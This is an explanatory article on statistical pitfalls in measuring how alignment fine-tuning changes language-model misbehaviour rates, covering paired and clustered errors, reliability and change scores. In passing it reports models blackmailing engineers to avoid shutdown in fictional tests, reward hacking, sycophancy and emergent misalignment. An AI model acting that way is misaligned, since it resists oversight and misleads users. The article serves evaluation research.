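# Statistical Pitfalls in Before-and-After Evaluations of Alignment Training

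## What a before-and-after evaluation measures

In a before-and-after evaluation, researchers give a model the same test before and after an intervention and treat the difference between the two scores as the intervention's effect. Researchers in medicine, education and psychology have long used this design on people. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, use it on large language models. They use it mostly to judge fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Chance affects both scores, so they can differ even if the model's behaviour stayed the same, or match even if it changed.

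### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants to know whether safety training has made a chatbot less willing to help with harmful requests. The developer collects several hundred such requests and gives each one to the model as a prompt. A language model writes its answer by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and full instructions on the next. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. A grader, usually a second language model with a written rubric, marks whether each answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The before score is the share of answers that do. The developer then fine-tunes the model, repeats the test with the same prompts, settings and grader, and calculates the change in score.

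EMERGE, a benchmark that Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues introduced in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), is a careful example of current practice. It measures emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. The benchmark has 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, with roughly 400 for each. The original and fine-tuned models each give ten answers per free-form prompt at temperature 1.0. Two grader models score every answer from 0 to 100, and a coherent answer that scores below 30 counts as misaligned. For twelve of their thirteen training sets, Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. They trained each model on each dataset only once.

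Important judgments depend on the difference between the before and after scores, including whether an alignment method works. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) starts with models deliberately made misaligned, fine-tunes them again on labels generated by consistency methods, and compares misalignment rates before and after that second step. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) in 80% of runs, but every method increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) more often than it reduced it.

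Developers also need to know whether fine-tuning for some other purpose did harm. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), training on examples that were all well-behaved in their own setting raised misalignment on gender-equality prompts from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. That increase is large enough to be clear without a significance test. Many shifts are less one-sided, and developers cannot guess their direction beforehand. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports changes that varied widely in size and sign across 121 fine-tunes of one model and 92 of another, with behaviour around copyright getting safer on average.

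A developer can use the scores to decide which checkpoint, or saved intermediate state of the model, to keep. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) proposes keeping the latest checkpoint that shows no statistically significant loss of alignment against a control. A drawback of this rule is that it selects a later checkpoint when the test is noisier.

Release decisions also rely on such tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first ran a live alignment assessment during training with its Claude 4 models. The assessment found several problems, including that the models tended to take drastic actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, and later rolled it back. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* says the evaluations before launch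 "generally looked good". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests over the expert testers who had felt that something was slightly off.

### Observed score, failure rate, error

Behind every prompt lies a quantity that nobody observes directly: its failure rate, the long-run share of the model's answers to that prompt that show the unwanted behaviour. Call it $p_i$ for prompt $i$. What the developer sees is $s_i$, the share of bad answers among the $K$ answers actually sampled. The measurement model says

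$$s_i = p_i + e_i$$

where the error $e_i$ averages zero over repeated sampling. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses this equation for language models, and it is also the founding equation of classical test theory, the standard psychological account of test scores. There, as van der Ark, Emons and colleagues (2026) set out in *Bias and precision in true-score estimation*, a person's true score is the average that person would get over endless repetitions of the test under identical circumstances. In a before-and-after evaluation the prompt takes the person's place. The swap even improves matters. People cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, as Wang (2025) observes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, so a second test of a person is never quite a fresh draw. For a model whose weights stay fixed and which starts each conversation anew, it is.

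With one answer per prompt, $s_i$ can only be 0 or 1, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out. A prompt with a 10% failure rate will therefore look safe nine times in ten. Even ten answers will include no failures about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies this gap between no observed failure and no chance of failure. The error from a single answer has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is zero for prompts that always or never fail and highest, at 0.25, for prompts that fail half the time. Averaging $K$ answers divides the variance by $K$.

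### Where the variation comes from

Generation noise, the variation between answers from one model to one prompt, is the easiest source of noise to demonstrate. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models under twenty combinations of temperature and random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Depending on the model, the verdict for 18–28% of the prompts changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and compliance. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token, the verdict changed for 5–12% of prompts, partly because the grader was inconsistent. The problem may ease as models improve, since *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that stronger models give more uniform answers.

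Prompts also differ from each other, so a different set of 400 would have given a different average. A developer can ignore this variation if the claim is only about these 400 requests, but not if it is about harmful requests in general. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that the choice of safety benchmark could change the verdict on a fine-tune. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), further alignment training brought a misaligned GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers close to zero on the standard test, but the rate was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%, with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) about coding.

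If a grader is equally harsh before and after training, its harshness largely cancels out when the scores are subtracted, so the choice of grader can affect the scores much more than the difference between them. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much scores depend on the choice of grader. Differences between three grader models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in scores on 141 safety items, and their disagreements over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how much noise one fixed grader adds to a difference. The grader contributed only 2–16% of the variability in a comparison and gave the same label 98.5% of the time on a second reading.

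A grader's errors no longer cancel out of a before-and-after comparison when fine-tuning changes the kind of answer being graded. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and some of the models then answered safety prompts with a single character. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, so the measured rise in harm was actually a loss of competence.

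Training also adds variation, because fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and two runs on identical data yield two different models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed produced a spread between runs roughly twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error that the benchmark's size implies. Kaplan's repeated fine-tunes, by contrast, agreed within their error margins. The size of this variation therefore differs between set-ups, and a study with one run per condition, such as EMERGE, cannot estimate it.

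The law of total variance shows how these sources add up. For answers and prompts it reads

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]}{K}$$

The variance of the observed scores equals the variance of the failure rates between prompts plus the average variance within a prompt, which shrinks with more answers per prompt. Random grading errors add to the within-prompt part. A training run's seed, however, can shift results on many prompts in the same direction, and collecting more prompts and answers will not average out that shared shift. Wang notes that training seeds violate the formula's assumption that errors are independent between prompts.

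### Reliability and the retest rule

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences and not from measurement error:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

Reliability describes a test together with its prompts. If every prompt had the same failure rate, reliability would be zero no matter how many answers one sampled, because there would be no real differences between prompts to find.

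Psychologists often estimate reliability by giving a test twice and correlating the results. *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* (Groh, 2025) shows that this works only if the true scores do not change between the two tests. Otherwise, even with independent errors, the correlation equals reliability multiplied by the stability of the true scores. A test with reliability 0.9 and stability 0.8 yields a correlation of 0.72. Evaluators of a language model should therefore correlate two samples from the same unmodified model rather than the before and after scores, because the intervention may have reshuffled the failure rates.

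Reliability also predicts what a second test of an unchanged model will show. For a prompt with first score $s_1$, in a set with mean $\mu$,

$$\text{expected retest score} = \mu + \rho\,(s_1 - \mu)$$

This is Kelley's formula, which van der Ark and colleagues treat as an estimator of the true score. It also estimates the retest score, since the new error averages zero. Scores move toward the mean because every observed score contains its own error. *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* (2025) explains that a score above the average has more likely than not had some upward luck, which does not repeat. *Limitations of the pre-post design*, a textbook chapter, gives an extreme case in which ten people each throw a die ten times and add up the results. The five lowest scorers can expect to improve on a second round, and the five highest to decline. Reliability is zero there,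 so everyone's expected retest score is the mean. This effect is called regression to the mean, and it is why a test made up only of prompts the model failed will show an improvement even if the model has not changed.

The rule holds on average over all prompts with a given first score. But van der Ark and colleagues warn that the raw score is usually the better estimate for a single prompt whose true failure rate is extreme.

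### The 400-prompt example

The example used throughout is a developer with 400 prompts whose failure rates follow a Beta(0.5, 1.5) distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The rates are concentrated near zero, with about two prompts in five failing less than 10% of the time and just under one in five failing more than half the time. Wang found that Beta distributions fit the spread of success rates in tests of correctness well. Safety tests may differ, but Larsen also observed many prompts that the model almost always handles properly and a minority of doubtful ones.

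The mean of this distribution is $0.5/2 = 0.25$. The variance between prompts is $(0.5 \times 1.5)/(2^2 \times 3) = 0.0625$, and the average variance within a prompt is $0.25 - 0.25^2 - 0.0625 = 0.125$. With one answer per prompt, reliability is therefore $0.0625/0.1875$, or 1/3. Averaging ten answers per prompt reduces the within-prompt variance to 0.0125 and raises reliability to 0.83.

If the one-answer test is run twice on the unchanged model, the average score stays near 25%, but about a quarter of the prompts get a different verdict the second time. About 100 prompts fail the first run. By the retest rule, each of them has an expected retest score of $0.25 + \tfrac{1}{3}(1 - 0.25) = 0.5$, so about 50 pass the second run. The 300 that passed the first run each have an expected retest score of 1/6, so about 50 of them fail the second.

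Suppose the developer's intervention cuts every prompt's failure rate by a fifth. A prompt at 90% drops to 72%, and one at 5%, which has little room to fall, drops to 4%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 25% | 20% |
| Variance between prompts | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| Average variance within a prompt | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| Reliability, one answer per prompt | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Reliability, ten answers per prompt | 0.83 | 0.77 |

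The developer sees none of this. A one-answer test shows perhaps 100 failures before training and 80 after, a fall of five points. Kaplan found that two samples from one unchanged model typically differed by about three points on a set of 180 prompts, so the developer may not be able to tell whether the fall is real.

Miller proposes averaging the per-prompt differences and comparing that average with its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation. Many psychometricians have long distrusted change scores altogether, because subtracting one noisy score from another keeps the noise of both and cancels much of the real difference. Other researchers use analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which compares the after scores of treated and untreated groups and uses regression to adjust for their baseline scores. Clinical psychologists, who have to decide whether a particular patient got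 better, use the reliable change index (RCI) to test each change against its own measurement error, and the same can be done for each prompt. For controlled experiments, Wang prefers to sample many more answers per prompt, until generation noise is too small to hide the effect.

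## The case for comparing average scores prompt by prompt

Most before-and-after evaluations compare two averages. A careful comparison averages the per-prompt differences and reports a standard error. Researchers in other fields have done this for decades. Miller applied the formulas to language-model tests in 2024, and others have since checked them on real data and built them into software.

The main argument for the method is that noise on single prompts largely cancels out in an average. In the retest of the unchanged model on 400 prompts, for example, about 50 new failures offset about 50 new passes. One answer per prompt is enough for an unbiased estimate of the average change, as long as the developer did not choose the prompts based on their first results. The developer does not need to know any prompt's failure rate or assume anything about how the rates vary.

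### Why pairing helps

For each of $n$ prompts, let $d_i$ be the change score, $s_i^{\text{after}} - s_i^{\text{before}}$. The average of these differences, $\bar d$, is exactly the difference between the two overall averages, so pairing does not alter the estimate. It alters the standard error, which comes from the spread of the differences:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

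This is usually smaller than the error from comparing two separate averages. The reason is in the formula for the variance of a difference:

$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \mathrm{Var}(s^{\text{before}}) + \mathrm{Var}(s^{\text{after}}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s^{\text{before}}, s^{\text{after}})$$

An unpaired comparison leaves out the covariance term, as if the two scores came from different sets of prompts. The covariance is positive if the prompts that often fail before training also tend to fail afterwards. The model samples fresh answers each time, so the errors in the two scores are independent and the covariance comes entirely from the failure rates. Wang compares the unpaired case to two students who sat different years' exams. The student with the higher mark may simply have had easier questions.

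In the 400-prompt example with one answer per prompt, each score has a variance of 0.1875. If the model has not changed, the unpaired standard error is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.1875/400}$, or 3.1 percentage points. The covariance between the before and after scores equals the variance of the failure rates across prompts, 0.0625, so the variance of the differences is $0.375 - 0.125 = 0.25$. The paired standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/400}$, or 2.5 points. An unpaired comparison would need 600 prompts to be as precise.

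Pairing removes a third of the variance here because the test's reliability is one third. If the answers were noisier, pairing would remove less, because two noisy scores cannot correlate strongly even if the underlying failure rates are identical.

The gain on real data is of a similar size. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six small open models on 1,497 multiple-choice questions. The standard error of a difference was about 1.3 points with pairing and 1.6 without. Pairing did not change the conclusions much, since 5 of the 15 comparisons were significant either way. Still, it requires no extra data if the developer has kept the score for each prompt.

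Readers of published results often have only the averages. Miller therefore recommends that researchers also report the correlation between the two sets of scores, so that readers can calculate the paired error. Without the correlation, readers can use Wang's rule of thumb that the paired error of a difference roughly equals the ordinary error of one model's score. In the example, this gives 2.2 points, slightly below the correct 2.5.

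### Prompts that belong together

The formula above treats every prompt as a separate piece of evidence. Many safety tests contain several wordings of one question, or several requests set in the same scenario, and a fine-tune that changes the answer to one wording will probably change the others too. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

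For each cluster $c$, the calculation sums the deviations of its prompts' differences from the average difference, then squares the total. If the differences within a cluster vary independently, their deviations partly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary paired error. If they all vary together, the cluster counts as a single observation.

A simpler formula helps with planning. If each cluster has $m$ prompts and the differences within a cluster correlate at $r$, clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)r$. Suppose the 400 prompts were 100 scenarios in four wordings each, with $r = 0.2$. The design effect would be 1.6, and the standard error would rise from 2.5 to 3.2 points, as if the test had 250 independent prompts.

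The correction can be much larger for a single model's score. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered error three times the ordinary one. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems from a benchmark that generates variants from templates. The model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With so few templates, adding more variants of each one hardly reduced the standard deviation.

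Subtracting one score from the other removes part of this inflation, because a passage that is hard before training is usually hard afterwards. The rest arises because training affects clusters differently. In Kaplan's comparisons of fine-tuned models, which used six paraphrases of each question, the design effect ranged from 0.9 to 3.0 and rose with the size of the behavioural shift. A null test, which checks a method by comparing two samples from the same model, can look fine even if the developer has ignored clustering, because an unchanged model's answers to two paraphrases vary independently.

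Analysts can also group scores too coarsely. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a statistical model that grouped questions by subject but did not match each question across the six models. Its standard error was 1.57 points, close to the unpaired value. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu tried the usual alternative, a cluster bootstrap, which estimates the standard error by resampling whole clusters from the test. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with ten templates, and 53% of the time on a coding benchmark with tasks from just two software repositories. Qiu got much better intervals by estimating the correlation within clusters from separate data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark.

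### The smallest change a test can detect

The developer can also use the standard error to judge, before any training, whether the test is worth running. At the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly that large, about half of all tests would miss it, because chance lowers the estimate as often as it raises it. For 80% of tests to detect the change, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so the minimum detectable change is about 2.8 standard errors.

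| 400 prompts, one answer each | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 3.1 points | 2.5 points |
| Minimum detectable change | 8.6 points | 7.0 points |
| Prompts needed to detect a 5-point change | about 1,180 | about 785 |

A seven-point fall is large when the starting rate is 25%. The intervention in the example lowers the average by five points, or two standard errors, so the developer has only about a 52% chance of a significant result. The tests that do reach significance are the ones in which chance exaggerated the effect, so they would show an average fall of about seven points instead of five.

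Precision is expensive because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts. Halving the minimum detectable change takes four times as many. Miller gives the number needed to detect a change of size $\delta$ with 80% probability as

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,\big(\omega^2 + \sigma^2_{\text{before}}/K + \sigma^2_{\text{after}}/K\big)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true changes across prompts, the two $\sigma^2$ terms are the average variances within a prompt, and $K$ is the number of answers per prompt. Averaging several answers therefore shrinks the last two terms. In a worked example, Miller writes that pairing two sets of scores with a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a third, but the formula gives a half, so the test in that example needs about 730 questions, not 969.

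When each prompt has one yes-or-no answer, only prompts whose verdict changed contribute to the variance, which is roughly the share of changed verdicts divided by $n$. In the example, a quarter of the 400 verdicts change, which again gives a standard error of 2.5 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that the minimum detectable change therefore depends on which systems are compared, as well as on the size of the test. In that study of video question-answering, some pairs of systems gave different verdicts on only 2.5–7.5% of questions. A gain of 3 points between such systems was better evidence than a gain of 3.5 points between systems that disagreed more often.

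A benchmark therefore has no single fixed precision. The smallest change that Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could detect was 11 points in one comparison and 23 in another. A developer who finds no significant change should report the confidence interval, because even a measured difference of zero in the 400-prompt example would be compatible with a true change of almost five points in either direction.

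### Rare behaviours and short tests

The most worrying behaviours are often rare. Kaplan notes that published rates of emergent misalignment in open models are often below 1%, and asks how much data it would take to tell a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. For independent yes-or-no answers, the variances of the two scores add up to

$$0.004 \times 0.996 + 0.009 \times 0.991 \approx 0.0129$$

and the number of answers needed from each model is

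$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.0129}{0.005^2} \approx 4{,}000$$

Even then, the comparison depends on about 16 bad answers from one model and 36 from the other. If the answers come from paraphrases with a design effect of 3, the number of answers required rises to about 12,000.

A developer might try to reach 4,000 by sampling 500 answers to each of eight questions. Kaplan objects to this kind of design, citing the eight-question test in the original study of emergent misalignment. If the claim is about the model's behaviour in general, the independent units are the eight questions. If differences within a question correlate at even 0.01, the design effect is about 6, and the 4,000 answers are equivalent to about 670 independent ones. At that correlation, sampling more answers to the same questions can never raise the equivalent number above 800. Kaplan allows that such tests can still be informative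 when researchers pool them across many models.

Normal-theory intervals, built from 1.96 standard errors, are also unreliable in short tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give tests before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback as a typical case of paired data. In their simulations, both the usual paired intervals and bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small samples. If a behaviour is rare and neither model shows it during the test, every difference is zero, so the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a broad range of possible rates and still allow for behaviour that didn't appear in the sample.

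Another option is a permutation test, which the Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers along with clustered intervals and sample-size calculations. If training had no effect, the before and after scores for each question could just as easily have been swapped. The library therefore repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random and counts how often the average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. For up to 12 questions, it tries every combination of signs.

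With eight questions, there are 256 possible combinations of signs for the differences. If all eight differences point the same way, the p-value is 2/256, or 0.8%, which is strong evidence. But if the behaviour is rare, several questions will probably show no difference. If only five questions show a difference, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 6%, so the test cannot reach significance at the 5% level.

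### What the error bar covers

Software makes the basic calculation easy. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a built-in metric for standard error, and UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* explains how to compute a clustered one. The developer still has to decide which sources of variation the error bar should include.

The choice of prompts is one source of uncertainty in an average score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents. Miller's formulas are for the second. Some benchmarks publish intervals that reflect only how much the score varies when the same model repeats the same tasks, and Messing advises treating these intervals as a lower bound on the uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench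 2.0, a test of AI agents, the published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. None of the 16 was clearly separate after Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent.

More broadly, Messing argues that ordinary standard errors ignore the choice of grader and the wording of the instructions. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, they were 53–70% smaller than standard errors that included these choices. More data makes this worse because the interval narrows around one grader's verdict. In a simulation with 2,000 chatbot comparisons, nominal 95% intervals contained the average verdict across graders and wordings only 78% of the time.

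These figures describe single scores and don't apply directly to a before-and-after difference, where a grader's constant harshness cancels out. Messing's framework does not yet measure whether a grader reacts differently to the two models' answers, but a developer can check this by having a second grader score the saved answers.

The 5% error rate also applies only to a single comparison. A developer who tests eight independent behaviours on an unchanged model has a 34% chance of at least one significant result. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared every pair, 19% of the simulations produced a false difference. In the real data on six models, two of the five significant differences were no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Chandrahas found the same problem in a published ranking of nine models on 14,042 questions, where three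 of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant. That analysis had to be unpaired because the scores for individual questions were not public.

### What the average leaves open

Even a precise average difference describes only the two models compared and does not identify the cause. The same five-point difference could come from the harmful examples in the training set, from further training itself, or from an unlucky random seed, and testing more prompts would only measure it more exactly.

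An average can also hide large changes if they go in opposite directions or affect only a few prompts. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, a harmful fine-tune did not measurably change the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour, although the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points. The developer also cannot find the affected prompts by listing the verdicts that changed. In the 400-prompt example, the intervention lowers every prompt's failure rate by a fifth, but a test with one answer per prompt would show about 60 prompts getting better and 40 getting worse.

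## The case against change scores, and the reply

Psychometricians have argued since the 1950s about how useful changes in single scores are, such as these 60 apparent improvements and 40 apparent declines. Critics say such changes are mostly noise. Defenders reply that the noise undermines comparisons between individuals but not the average change, and the best-known critics agreed with them on this.

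### The objection

Lord (1956), in *The Measurement of Growth*, asked how much a student had really learned between two tests. He used a numerical example to show that the commonsense method, subtracting the first score from the second, works poorly. A first score that is low by chance makes the gain look large, because the error enters the difference with its sign reversed. Lord proposed a regression formula that estimates the true gain from both scores.

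The formula uses the second score even to estimate where the student started. Cronbach and Furby (1970) explain in *How We Should Measure "Change"* that if two students got the same first score and one did better later, that student probably had the higher true score at the first test.

The 400-prompt example shows how far subtraction can mislead. With one answer per prompt before training and one after, there are four possible outcomes:

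| Before | After | Prompts | Change score | Average true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | 60 | −100 points | −8.3 points |
| Pass | Fail | 40 | +100 points | −7.5 points |
| Fail | Fail | 40 | 0 | −12.5 points |
| Pass | Pass | 260 | 0 | −2.7 points |

The 40 prompts that appeared to get worse improved almost as much as the 60 that appeared to get better. The prompts that failed both times improved most, but their change score is zero. A failure on either occasion suggests a high failure rate, and the intervention reduced the highest rates by the most percentage points. Subtraction cancels the two failures, whereas in a regression both would predict a large fall in the failure rate. But to use the regression, the developer needs good estimates of the reliabilities and the before-after correlation.

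Cronbach and Furby went further and argued that researchers rarely need change scores at all. Researchers who want to know what kind of person gains most from a treatment can predict the after score from the before score and other characteristics, without calculating anyone's gain. Others want to pick out individuals, such as underachievers who need help. Cronbach and Furby thought raw gains were a nearly indefensible basis for this, and preferred to compare each person's result with the result expected for people who started out alike. They warned that luck is very hard to rule out even then. A third group uses a difference to define a concept, such as self-satisfaction, measured as the gap between how people rate themselves and how they would like to be. Cronbach and Furby saw no reason to assume that the two ratings deserve equal weight.

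They also doubted that a test always measures the same thing both times. In studies of motor skills, early scores depended partly on how quickly people understood the task, and later scores depended more on coordination. Fine-tuned models can change in a similar way. For example, some of the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained began to answer safety prompts with a single character.

For experiments, Cronbach and Furby advised comparing the after scores of the treated and untreated groups. For a study of a single group, however, they wrote that the difference between the two sample means is the best available estimate of the average true change. Estimating each person's true gain and then averaging would give the same number. A developer who tests one model before and after training has this single-group design, with prompts in place of people. Their closing advice, that researchers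 who ask about gains should ordinarily "frame their questions in other ways", is therefore not an argument against comparing averages.

### The reliability of a difference

The objection rests on a formula. Let $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ be the variances of the before and after scores, $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ their reliabilities, and $r$ the correlation between them. By the definition of reliability, the true scores have variances $\rho_x\sigma_x^2$ and $\rho_y\sigma_y^2$. If the errors are independent, the true scores also have the same covariance as the observed ones, $r\sigma_x\sigma_y$. The reliability of the change is the variance of the true changes divided by the variance of the observed changes:

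$$\rho_D = \frac{\rho_x\sigma_x^2 + \rho_y\sigma_y^2 - 2 r \sigma_x \sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 - 2 r \sigma_x \sigma_y}$$

If both tests have the same variance and the same reliability $\rho$, this simplifies to

$$\rho_D = \frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}$$

If two tests each have a respectable reliability of 0.8 and their scores correlate at 0.4, the change scores have a reliability of 0.67. That reliability falls to 0.33 at a correlation of 0.7, and to zero at 0.8. A high correlation means that the cases largely kept their order and spacing, so subtraction removes most of the real differences between them but none of the independent errors. The covariance that makes a paired comparison of averages more precise therefore also makes individual change scores less reliable.

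A correlation can be high in this sense and still look low. In the 400-prompt example with one answer per prompt, the before and after scores correlate at only 0.29. But with reliabilities of 1/3 and 1/4, noise would not let them correlate any higher, even though the two sets of failure rates are perfectly correlated. The formula gives

$$\rho_D = \frac{0.0625 + 0.04 - 0.10}{0.1875 + 0.16 - 0.10} = \frac{0.0025}{0.2475} \approx 0.01$$

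About 1% of the variance in the change scores comes from real differences between prompts in how much the model changed. Collecting ten answers per prompt reduces the total variance to 0.027 and raises the reliability, the share of variance due to real differences, to 0.09. That is still very low, and reaching 0.5 would take 98 answers per prompt.

The formula needs adjusting if the errors in the two scores are related. Cronbach and Furby call two scores "linked" if, for example, the same observer made both, and they expected linked scores to correlate more strongly than independent ones. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, point out that the usual formula then understates the reliability of the change, because shared errors partly cancel in the subtraction. The random errors in a model's sampled answers are independent, but a grader that misreads a prompt the same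 way both times produces a shared error.

### Why the average survives

The reliability of a change score depends on how much the true changes differ from one another. If training lowered every failure rate by the same amount, its reliability would be zero, however precisely the developer had measured the change. For this reason, Collins (1996) questioned in *Is reliability obsolete?* whether the traditional idea of reliability is relevant to change at all.

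Williams and Zimmerman, in *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*, supported Collins with an example from a single test. Six people all have a true score of 100, and the errors are around a ten-billionth of a point. The scores are extremely precise, but their reliability is zero. Williams and Zimmerman also corrected one detail in Collins's example, which assumed no error at all. Reliability is then undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

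The standard error determines how well we can detect a change in an average. With one answer per prompt, the five-point fall in the 400-prompt example is two standard errors from zero, although the change scores have a reliability of only 0.01. With ten answers per prompt, the standard error shrinks to $\sqrt{0.027/400}$, or 0.8 points, and the fall is about six standard errors from zero. This is very strong evidence that the average changed, even though the reliability of the change scores is only 0.09.

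Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, pointed out that with measurement error held constant, a significance test on change scores is most powerful when their reliability is zero. Overall and Woodward (1976), in *Reassertion of the paradoxical power of tests of significance*, added that power rises continuously as reliability falls to zero, so the paradox holds even when people change by different amounts.

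Suppose a different intervention also lowers the average failure rate from 25% to 20%, and leaves the rates as spread out as they were in the original example's after test. But this intervention reshuffles the rates, which fall sharply on some prompts and rise sharply on others.

| Ten answers per prompt | Every rate cut by a fifth | Rates reshuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 5 points | 5 points |
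| Standard deviation of true changes | 5 points | 30 points |
| Reliability of change | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Fall in standard errors | 6.1 | 3.0 |

The reshuffled prompts have far more reliable change scores, but their average change is less precise because it depends more on which prompts the developer chose. If the claim concerns only these 400 prompts, the choice of prompts adds no error, and the standard error is 0.8 points either way.

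Zimmerman, Williams and Zumbo explain the paradox in *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences* (1993). Reliability depends on the ratio of true variance to error variance, while statistical power depends on their sum. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces the error variance, which raises both reliability and power. When the change is more uniform across prompts, the true variance is smaller, so power is higher but reliability is lower. A developer therefore cannot judge a test of the average change by reliability alone.

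Humphreys and Drasgow (1989) still objected, in *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power*, that the statistical model behind the paradox rarely suits psychological data. In a rejoinder, *Paradoxes, contradictions, and illusions*, they insisted that a powerful test of a difference requires reliable measurement.

Much of this disagreement was about which reliability mattered. Overall's *Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve* accepted that the original scores should be reliable, since noise weakens the before-after correlation that makes subtraction worthwhile. In a randomized experiment with a low correlation, change scores can even give a weaker test than the after scores alone. The paper denied only that the further loss of reliability from subtracting the scores was a reason to distrust a comparison of averages. In the 400-prompt example, ten answers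 per prompt raise the before-after correlation from 0.29 to 0.80, which makes the average change much more precise even though the individual changes remain unreliable.

### Where change scores do fail

The critics' case is much stronger when a developer wants to know which prompts changed most. In the example, a list of the "most improved" prompts would mostly reflect luck. Reliability is the squared correlation between observed and true scores, so the observed changes correlate with the true changes at 0.10 with one answer per prompt and 0.30 with ten.

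Lord (1958), in *The Utilization of Unreliable Difference Scores*, calculated how often a difference score leads to the right judgment about a student, and concluded that even a very unreliable one can be quite useful. Its usefulness depends on how much harm a wrong judgment would do. For normally distributed scores, a change with a reliability of 0.09 puts two cases in the right order about 60% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.01 does so about 53% of the time. The first might help a developer decide which transcripts to read, but neither would support a claim that training fixed the model's behavior on a particular prompt. Clinical psychologists use the RCI for similar claims about individual patients.

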